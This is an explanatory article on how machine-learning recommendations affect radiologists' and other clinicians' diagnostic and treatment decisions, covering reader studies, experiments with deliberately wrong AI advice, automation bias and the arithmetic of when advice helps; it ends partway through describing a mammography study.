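# How machine-learning recommendations influence the diagnostic and treatment decisions of radiologists and other clinicians

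## How AI advice reaches clinicians and how its influence is measured

Machine-learning recommendations in medicine are outputs of computer models that clinicians see while they decide about a patient. A model learns statistical patterns from many past cases and applies them to a new one. The resulting AI advice may be a probability of pneumonia, a box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a ranked list of drugs or a paragraph of text. Radiology adopted these tools early because much of a radiologist's work is classifying images. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55 companies offered 119 radiology products in 2020, most of which supported a radiologist rather than working alone.

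The clinician usually makes the final decision and may ignore correct advice or accept incorrect advice, so the model's accuracy alone does not determine how accurate the decision will be. Researchers therefore compare aided decisions, which clinicians make with AI advice, with unaided decisions, which they make without it. They also study overrides, which are final decisions that depart from the advice.

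### One X-ray and one prescription

A patient with chest symptoms sees a doctor, who requests an X-ray, and a radiographer takes the image, which joins a worklist. Hours or days later, a radiologist reads it alongside the doctor's notes, decides which abnormalities are present and writes a report. The doctor then orders a scan, starts treatment or does nothing. The notes strongly affect how the radiologist interprets the image. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the lung that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The model in their experiment received only the image.

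AI advice can enter this sequence before anyone looks at the image. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at five English hospital trusts where a commercial model analysed each X-ray as soon as the radiographer had taken it. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted staff to suspected abnormal images so that they could report those first. On every day, the person writing the report could see the model's marks on the image, so the software could affect the reading as well as the order of the work.

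Advice that appears during the reading is called concurrent. With a "second reader" device, the clinician sees the output only after finishing a normal interpretation. The advice came even later in the breast screening programme that *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes. Two people read every mammogram and a third decided when they disagreed, all without seeing the model's output. If they chose not to recall a woman but the model's output favoured recall, two or three senior readers looked again, now with the suspicious regions marked.

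A model can also determine whether a clinician reads an examination at all. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of screening studies, covers "gate-keeper" schemes in which software clears very-low-risk mammograms without a human reading. These schemes removed between 20% and 70% of examinations from the reading queue. They are an example of a delegation rule, which assigns each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone or a clinician with AI advice. Even when clinicians read every examination, the absence of an AI mark can influence them. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

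*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which prescribers chose antidepressants based on written patient histories rather than images. Each history includes how long the patient has been depressed, which drug has already failed and another condition that might rule a drug out. Before choosing, the prescriber also sees a list of five drugs with one recommendation at the top. For each drug, the list gives the predicted likelihood that the patient will stay on it for at least three months and the risk that the patient will stop taking it. One patient has hypertensive heart disease, which makes venlafaxine a less-preferred choice, so a prescriber who recognizes this has grounds to override a recommendation of venlafaxine.

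### Scoring the decision

Researchers score a decision by comparing it with a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that marks abnormalities in radiology images, lists the usual sources of this standard: a biopsy or laboratory test, a later scan or examination, the output of another device, or the judgement of reviewing clinicians.

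Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or model labels positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases labeled negative. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to four patients with pneumonia, and 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to five patients without it. With a cut-off of 0.5, it correctly labels three of the four patients with pneumonia (75% sensitivity) and four of the five without it (80% specificity). Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% but reduces specificity to 60%.

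The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures a model's performance across all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn diseased case has a higher score than a randomly drawn healthy one. The nine patients form 20 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The model gives the diseased patient the higher score in 17 of these pairs, so its AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

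None of these measures depends directly on how common the disease is, so they can mislead. Woznitza and colleagues had experts review 28,261 X-rays on which the model and the written report disagreed about some finding. Among these images, the model had a specificity of 98% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but it raised 11 correct alarms and 447 false ones.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an enlarged heart, for example, shows only on imaging, during surgery or at autopsy. Where a good test does exist, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-ray already looked suspicious, so the confirmed diagnoses come from an unrepresentative group. Agarwal and colleagues instead used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who each gave a probability for every condition in 324 patients. A condition counted as present if the average exceeded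 50%. The correct prescription is even harder to establish, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on a drug they did not take. Jacobs and colleagues had five psychopharmacologists rate 24 antidepressants for each vignette.

A panel-based score measures agreement with the panel, so a clinician who is right when the panel is wrong is marked wrong. Panels also vary in quality. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that relied on one. Panels most often had two members, only 29 studies reported anything about how the panel handled disagreements, and 67 left out key information about the method. Some panels saw the result of the test under study, which could bias their verdict towards it.

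### Four outcomes

With a reference standard, researchers can sort every aided decision by whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used the same classification in a non-medical study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 lay people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
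|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Correct decision: 54.2% | Error: 20.8% |
| **Advice wrong** | Error: 15.3% | Correct decision: 9.7% |

Participants decided correctly 63.9% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have raised this to 75%, because about two-thirds of the recommendations they overrode were correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the standard terms over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice.

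The table cannot show whether a person who agrees with the AI was influenced by it, because they may have held that view already. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only where the person's first answer differed from the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined such disagreements across ten datasets, four of them medical. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right.

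Other measures track how much people change their answers after seeing advice, but not whether the change is an improvement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice, which is how far they shift towards it on a continuous scale. If a radiologist starts at a 30% probability of cancer, sees an AI estimate of 80% and ends at 50%, they have moved 20 of the 50 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.4 whether or not the patient has cancer.

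### When advice starts to help

The four outcomes combine into a single formula for aided accuracy. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *R* the clinician's accuracy on those cases and *W* the clinician's accuracy on the rest. Aided accuracy *T* is then

*T* = *aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*

Mishra and colleagues use the same weighted sum with *a* fixed at 0.75. In their simplest condition, participants accepted 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice, for a weighted sum of 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%.

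Now let *B* be unaided accuracy. Advice helps when *aR* + (1 − *a*)*W* is greater than *B*. Collecting the terms in *a* gives *a*(*R* − *W*) > *B* − *W*. As long as clinicians do better with right advice than with wrong advice, the break-even accuracy of the AI is

*a*\* = (*B* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*)

Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time unaided, 85% of the time with right advice and 50% of the time with wrong advice. Right advice raises this radiologist's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 25, so it takes two and a half right recommendations to offset a wrong one. The AI therefore improves the radiologist's overall accuracy only if it is right more than (75 − 50) / (85 − 50), or about 71%, of the time. An AI that is right 80% of the time raises the radiologist's accuracy to 78%, while one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 71%.

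In this example, an AI slightly less accurate than the radiologist can still help, because the radiologist filters out some of its errors. An AI more accurate than the radiologist can also do harm. If correct advice raised the radiologist's accuracy from 75% to only 80% and wrong advice cut it to 40%, the AI would need to be 87.5% accurate to break even, so one with 85% accuracy would make the radiologist less accurate.

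Berger and colleagues base their own formula on how people respond to advice that contradicts their judgment. For yes-or-no decisions, it shows how *R* and *W* depend on those responses. If a clinician adopts a share *h* of contradicting advice when it is right and a share *f* when it is wrong, then *R* = *B* + (1 − *B*)*h* and *W* = *B*(1 − *f*). The radiologist with the 71% threshold has an *h* of 40% and an *f* of one-third. Using the averages from the ten datasets, 34% for *h* and 20% for *f*, while keeping *B* at 75% lowers the threshold to about 64%.

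All this assumes that *B* is the same for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. It often isn't, because a blurred or unusual image can mislead both the clinician and the AI. Berger and colleagues found evidence of this when they had a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, break ties between the first person and the AI. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of ties when it was right, but rejected it in only 47% when it was wrong, so unaided people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. Measuring unaided accuracy separately for each group of cases solves the problem. If the radiologist's 75% were really 80% where the AI is right and 60% where it is wrong, right advice would raise accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice would lower it by 10, and the break-even accuracy would be 10/15, or 67%.

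The formula also weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. It gives aided sensitivity when applied only to diseased cases and aided specificity when applied only to healthy ones.

### Harm, automation bias and automation neglect

Harm from wrong advice is the drop in accuracy from unaided work on cases where the advice is wrong. For the 75% radiologist, it was 25 percentage points. Automation bias concerns the reasoning behind a decision and means giving automated advice more weight than its reliability warrants. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Automation neglect is the opposite error, giving the advice too little weight relative to one's own judgement.

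AI advice can lead a doctor into error even when the doctor is not biased. Suppose a doctor who is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of image believes this one is normal. An AI that is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the doctor's, indicates disease. If disease and health were equally likely beforehand, the odds favour the AI by 4 to 1.5, which is a 73% chance of disease. The doctor should switch, and will be wrong in 27% of such cases. A study that included only the cases where the AI was wrong would record a loss of accuracy, although the doctor had weighed the evidence correctly. Some authors nonetheless call any such loss automation bias.

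Treating a doctor's and an AI model's judgments as independent is a strong assumption when both have studied the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for the error of treating the AI's advice as new evidence when it rests partly on what the doctor has already seen. Their formal model of belief updating separates this error from others.

### What different studies can measure

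In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same stored cases with and without advice, which yields *T* and *B*. If they see the same case in separate sessions, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that their memory of it fades. Researchers usually add diseased cases because real screening would supply too few. Readers who notice this may start calling more images abnormal. Readers also know that no patient's care depends on their answers.

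An accurate model makes few errors, which leaves little data for estimating *W*, so some experimenters deliberately include wrong advice. Because they choose *a* themselves, the overall accuracy in such an experiment is a poor forecast of accuracy in practice, and separate results for right and wrong advice are more useful. An experiment also needs an unaided comparison to show how many of the mistakes were due to the advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) gave physicians eight chest X-rays, all with advice, which was wrong for two. Its data show how often physicians went along with wrong advice, but not how many would have made the same mistake alone.

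Live trials involve real patients and real delays, but they test only what the researchers randomise. In the English trial, prioritisation cut the median wait for a report from 47 to 34 hours but did not significantly change the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. Readers saw the model's marks on all days, so the comparison cannot show whether the marks changed what they reported.

| Design | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
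|---|---|---|
| Reader study | Show clinicians stored cases with and without AI advice | Does the advice change accuracy on these cases? |
| Planted-error experiment | Insert wrong advice on purpose | How often do clinicians follow wrong advice and, with an unaided comparison, how much accuracy do they lose? |
| Live randomised trial | Vary the use of AI by lot during routine care | Does it change care or patients' outcomes? |
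| Delegation calculation | Apply different delegation rules to recorded decisions | Which cases should go to the AI, to a clinician or to both? |
| Mock-jury experiment | Ask lay people to judge a fictional malpractice case | How does following or overriding AI advice affect blame? |

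## Reader studies that compare radiologists with and without AI

Much of the evidence on AI advice in radiology comes from reader studies, particularly multireader, multicase studies, in which the same radiologists read the same images with and without AI.

### How a multireader study works

Reader studies use old images for which researchers have a reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 such studies. Half used fewer than 160 images, and the smallest used 28. The median number of readers was 5.5.

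Each radiologist reads the cases either with or without the AI, then reads them again the other way after a washout interval, which ranged from a week to six months in the reviewed studies. Ideally, half the readers start with the AI and half without it. If everyone read unaided first, any benefit from practice, or from remembering a difficult image, would count as a benefit of the AI. Four of the 34 studies had no washout. Their readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and could then change their minds. This design records exactly which answers changed, but readers also get a second look at every image when they use the AI.

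To score the study, researchers subtract each reader's unaided score from the same reader's aided score and average the differences. The average has more than one source of error, because other readers might have gained more or less and other images might have been easier or harder. With *J* readers and *N* images, its variance is roughly

σ²(readers)/*J* + σ²(images)/*N* + σ²(rest)/(*JN*)

Suppose five readers truly gain 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points. The average gain is 6 points, but its standard error is 1.4 points even with unlimited images, because only adding readers reduces the error that comes from differences between them. Twenty readers with the same spread would halve the standard error to 0.7 points. Seven of the 34 studies had only two readers, which provides very little evidence about radiologists in general.

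### From the 2021 chest X-ray study to 2026

The chest X-ray studies in that review all concerned lung nodules or lung cancer. By 2021 developers also had models that labelled a large share of the findings visible on a chest X-ray, and Seah and colleagues tested one with radiologists in a multireader study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Seah later co-wrote *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (2021), in which radiologists did their daily reporting with a model that covered 124 findings.

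*Machine Learning Augmented Interpretation of Chest X-rays*, a 2023 review of 46 studies, reports how well such models performed on their own. The most comprehensive model covered 124 findings with an average AUC of 0.96, and the next covered 72 with an average of 0.77. These averages give rare and common abnormalities equal weight, and they don't measure how well radiologists perform with the software.

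A high AUC also does not indicate how many false alarms a tool raises at the cut-off its users work with. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) describes a comparison of four commercial tools with 72 radiologists on 2,040 chest X-rays. The tools and the radiologists missed findings at similar rates, but the tools raised more false alarms.

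Newer reader studies apply the same design to other kinds of images, and their results vary widely. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Singapore, 2025) compared readers at three levels of seniority. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) had three radiologists look for this condition, in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) had 13 readers look for eight abnormal findings.

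| Images and readers | Sensitivity, unaided → aided | Specificity, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, junior residents | 56.9% → 61.6% | 94.6% → 96.3% |
| Mammograms, senior residents | 55.4% → 64.1% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| Mammograms, consultants | 68.5% → 70.5% | 96% → 97% |
| Children's abdominal X-rays, radiologists | 49.7% → 47.6% | 77.1% → 93.0% |
| Fetal ultrasound, mixed readers | 54.2% → 88.5% | 80.7% → 87.9% |

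In the mammography rows, consultants gained less sensitivity than junior residents (2 points versus 4.7), but the study was too small to establish that experts gain less than trainees. The 95% confidence interval for the consultants' change runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.4, which includes the residents' gain. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their pooled data, where sensitivity rose from 62% to 77% among readers with under five years of experience and from 77% to 85% among those with ten years or more.

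In the ultrasound study, every reader's sensitivity improved, by 18 to 66 points. In the abdominal X-ray study, unlike the others, the radiologists' sensitivity did not change with AI, even though the model detected 81.7% of the affected children, far more than they did. Almost all the benefit was in specificity, and much of that came from one radiologist who had raised many false alarms without AI and whose specificity rose by 37.6 points with it.

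### When the AI drafts the report

A generative model can write a full report for the radiologist to check and edit. The whole draft then serves as advice, including what it omits. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (2026) lists a multireader study of chest X-rays in which AI drafts sped up reporting and improved sensitivity without lowering overall report quality.

Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an independent test of draft reports written by an earlier Harrison model. The hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran the test in 2025, with 113 participants who made 2,840 evaluations of reports on 117 cases. They judged 65.4% of the model's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports written by radiologists. Since the participants also rejected a fifth of the radiologists' reports, some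 of the rejected drafts probably reflect differences of opinion, and the 14-point gap is a better guide to the model's weakness than its 35% rejection rate.

The largest recent evaluation is a preliminary study of First Read, a drafting tool from the company Aidoc, covering more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent subspecialist radiologists rated finished reports without knowing which ones had involved First Read. Aidoc released the results on November 30, and the trade outlet Imaging Technology News published them in *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Aidoc (2026) had announced in June that the FDA had granted the chest X-ray version a "breakthrough" designation, which gives access to priority review (MedTech Dive) but is not an approval.

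The reviewers found discrepancies of likely clinical importance in 4.4% of CT reports written without First Read and 2.4% of those written with it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 4.8% and 3.3%. Aidoc presents these differences as relative reductions of 45% and 31%, which amount to 20 fewer such discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. The rates without First Read look ordinary, since *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing radiology reports, puts discrepancies at about 3–5% of routine readings.

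Blinding the reviewers was a strength. But the vendor developed the tool and announced the result, and a second radiologist's opinion is a weaker reference standard than a biopsy. The figures also measure the effect of First Read only if the reports with and without it came from comparable patients and radiologists. A multireader study ensures this by having the same radiologists read the same cases with and without the tool.

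Drafts can also read well but contain errors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models on a range of tasks. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26–36%.

### Better than unaided, worse than the better partner

Results vary so much between studies that pooled estimates are useful, as long as the reader keeps track of the baseline for comparison. Researchers call it augmentation when clinicians with AI outperform clinicians without it, and synergy or complementarity when they also outperform AI alone.

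Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gathered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

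People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

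Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed two reader studies covering six clinical settings and 8,723 readings. In all six settings, aided clinicians did better than unaided ones but worse than the model alone. In one melanoma setting, aided clinicians scored 0.084 above unaided ones and 0.021 below the model, though the latter difference had a standard error of 0.011 and could be due to chance.

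For cancer imaging, Zhao and colleagues could pool 23 of their 34 studies. With AI, sensitivity rose from about 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. They describe the overall improvement in accuracy as not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence against a benefit than it seems. Only two studies reported confidence intervals for the difference between readers' results with and without AI, so the reviewers had to compare the aided and unaided averages as if they came from separate groups. This loses the main advantage of testing the same readers under both conditions. The gain also varied by type of image, with sensitivity for lung cancer rising from 55% to 62% on chest X-rays and from 78% to 89% on CT.

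In a newer review, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) note that some studies of lung nodules on CT have found more false positives with AI. In Zhao and colleagues' four lung CT studies, specificity rose slightly with AI, from 72% to 77%, but the intervals were wide enough that it may actually have fallen.

Researchers disagree about which baseline matters. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) argues for comparing physicians with AI to physicians working alone, since regulators require human oversight and the AI has a supporting role. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this measure, called augmentation, where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that a human reader may be worth keeping to catch rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. Both points are reasonable for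 decisions about buying software, but a radiologist deciding whether to override the AI also needs the comparison with the AI alone, as the arithmetic below shows.

Another objection is that the experiments never gave people a chance to get good at using AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most overlooked design features that help people learn. The objection is fairly strong for reader studies, because a radiologist who never finds out which recommendations were wrong can't learn when to distrust them.

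### What can shift the result

In the studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed, about 49% of patients on average had cancer. Readers using AI had a pooled sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 87%. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 images show cancer, readers correctly call 395 of them and raise 65 false alarms, so 86% of their positive calls are right. If only 10 show cancer, they find about 8 and raise 129 false alarms, so 6% of their positive calls are right. The share of the AI's own alerts that are correct also falls when cancer is rarer. Because most alerts in a disease-rich study are correct, the study will tend to overstate how useful alerts are in screening.

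Reader studies can also make the benefit of AI look smaller, because readers who expect disease look harder for it, which raises their sensitivity without AI and leaves less room for improvement. The choice of cases can matter more than their number. One study of oesophageal cancer used 52 cancers, all of which the hospital's radiologists had initially missed, so readers were almost certain to score poorly without AI. Cases can also be too simple. RSNA points out that most earlier tests of AI used images with a single disease or none, while real patients may have several.

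Enriched samples make reader studies practical. At 10 cancers per 1,000 images, each radiologist would have to read 10,000 images twice, once with AI and once without, to see 100 cancers. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the proportion of cases with disease, and both conditions contain the same cases. Regulators accept such samples. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, lists a study with 50 aneurysms in 200 cases. Enriched samples are suitable for comparing aided with unaided readers on those cases, but not for studying how readers behave when they see a hundred false alerts for every few true ones.

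Readers know they are being tested, and it is hard to predict which way this biases the results. If they take extra care, their unaided accuracy rises and they check the AI's advice more thoroughly, so the study understates both the AI's benefit and the harm from its errors. If they take less care because no patient is at risk, the study overstates both. The standard defence is to have the same people read with and without the AI, which cancels out the change in effort only if it is the same in both conditions. It may not be, because readers always know when they have the AI and may work less hard when they do.

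In a reader study, withholding the doctor's notes on a patient's history handicaps the radiologist but not a model that sees only the image. That lowers *B* and probably exaggerates the gain from AI. It also removes one of the radiologist's best reasons to override the AI, such as knowing that a patient has no cough, so wrong advice may look more harmful than it would be in practice. The omission can be defended as a way to isolate the reading of the image, but this defence weakens as models use more than the image. Harrison.Rad 1.5, for example, can also draw on earlier images and clinical context when it drafts reports, so a study without them would handicap both the radiologist and the model.

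Companies that fund reader studies have reasons to choose favourable cases and publish favourable results, so these studies probably overstate the benefit of AI. Company involvement is common. For example, *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) lists the developer Imagen Technologies among its author affiliations. Vaccaro and colleagues found statistical signs of publication bias in comparisons of aided with unaided people, as in reader studies, but none when they compared aided people with either the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Their tests cannot show whether companies were responsible. Developers can answer that regulators expect them to supply this evidence, and that blinded outside reviewers, as in the First Read study, limit what a sponsor can influence. Those safeguards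 protect the scoring but do not guarantee that unfavourable studies get published.

Zhao and colleagues could partly test for re-reading bias. They had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, mostly because of the order of readings. When they left out seven studies with no washout period or no information about order, sensitivity still rose with AI, from 61% to 74%. Memory of the images is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

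### Why an average gain says little about a single override

An average gain in accuracy does not show how much wrong AI advice harms radiologists' decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and raises radiologists' accuracy from 75% to 80%. One group of radiologists might be right 90% of the time with right advice and 40% with wrong advice (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80). Another might be right 85% of the time with right advice and 60% with wrong advice (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80). Both groups would have a published gain of 5 points. But if their unaided accuracy is 75% both on cases the AI gets right and on cases it gets wrong, wrong advice lowers the first group's accuracy by 35 points and the second group's by 15.

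The AI's own accuracy narrows things down. For yes-or-no decisions,

aided accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

When aided readers score below the AI, they have overridden it wrongly more often than correctly. The people classifying birds scored 17 points above the AI by overriding it, while the people judging hotel reviews scored 4 points below. The comparison with the AI alone therefore matters to clinicians even where nobody proposes using the AI without a clinician.

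This net figure can hide the fact that radiologists override the model both when it is right and when it is wrong. In the study of children's abdominal X-rays, the model was right on 81.7% of affected children, while the three radiologists using it were right on 47.6%. They therefore overrode a correct finding of disease in at least 34% of those readings. Among unaffected children, the model was right 81.7% of the time and the radiologists 93%, so they correctly dismissed a false alarm in at least 11% of readings. A radiologist cannot tell from these averages whether the model is right about the next child.

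Studies that record answers before and after the advice measure its influence more directly. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis, saw the suggestions of a language-model system and diagnosed again. Each physician corrected less than half of their initial errors, with rates from 35.4% to 47.2%. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an experiment with 227 radiologists that found no average improvement with AI. Follow-up work found that AI helped some radiologists and harmed others.

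Most reader studies are too small to measure how well radiologists perform when the AI is wrong. With 160 images and a model that is right 90% of the time, each radiologist sees 16 wrong recommendations. If the radiologist gets half of those cases right, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 75%.

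## Imaging experiments that plant wrong AI advice

Ordinary reader studies contain few wrong recommendations, so some researchers add them, either by inventing wrong advice or by choosing many cases that a real model got wrong. Jacobs and colleagues did this with antidepressant recommendations. Much of the imaging evidence on automation bias comes from four experiments, two with chest X-rays and two with mammograms.

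### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw the same eight X-rays online, each with a short patient history and a proposed diagnosis. The proposed diagnosis was wrong for two of the eight patients, chosen at random for each participant. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing as well as experts.

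Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI did not significantly change the accuracy of final diagnoses in either group, so radiologists' ratings were a poor guide to whether they would follow the advice.

Whether the advice was right affected accuracy far more than who had supposedly written it. Radiologists' accuracy was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' was 38 points lower. Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians. These figures imply that radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 38%. The scoring was lenient,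 because anyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if their own alternative was also wrong.

Gaube and colleagues gave each physician only two cases with wrong advice, too few to establish their conclusion that some physicians are consistently susceptible to it. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both by luck alone, which is close to what happened.

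In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings and deciding what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the accuracy figures with each group's average experience, reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

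| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but almost none when it was right. The inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at BI-RADS at a median of two. They were also much more likely than the very experienced group to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of error that sends healthy women for further tests. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch calls it surprising that the wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists.

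Nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without advice, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm from wrong advice. If they would have been right half the time on their own, each part is about 30 points. If they would have been right 30% of the time, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 10 points and right advice raised it by 50. The review *Augmentation or erosion* is therefore too generous when it describes the experiment as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

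### How much accuracy wrong advice costs

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) included unaided readings, which Gaube's and Dratsch's experiments lack. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan, first without AI and then in three sessions with results from what they believed were AI programs. One of the researchers had chosen every result. He gave 78 patients the correct result, but labelled four patients with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal". The researchers dropped one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story.

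On the four cancers labelled normal, the remaining five radiologists missed 2.7% unaided and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the wrong advice, depending on the session. On the eight patients wrongly labelled abnormal, they recommended an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time unaided and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with the advice. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so a miss rate of 33% is only six or seven readings.

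Bernstein and colleagues think the true effect is larger, partly because they planted errors on cases that radiologists were likely to get right, where misleading them would be harder. This choice could equally have made the harm look bigger. Advice to ignore a cancer does no harm if the radiologist would have missed it anyway, so it can cause more misses among radiologists who find 97% of such cancers unaided.

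Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham used a commercial AI system's own mistakes. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with AI marks, while a camera tracked their eyes.

 

The researchers deliberately chose many cases the system had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women, and it was right about the other 32 cases.

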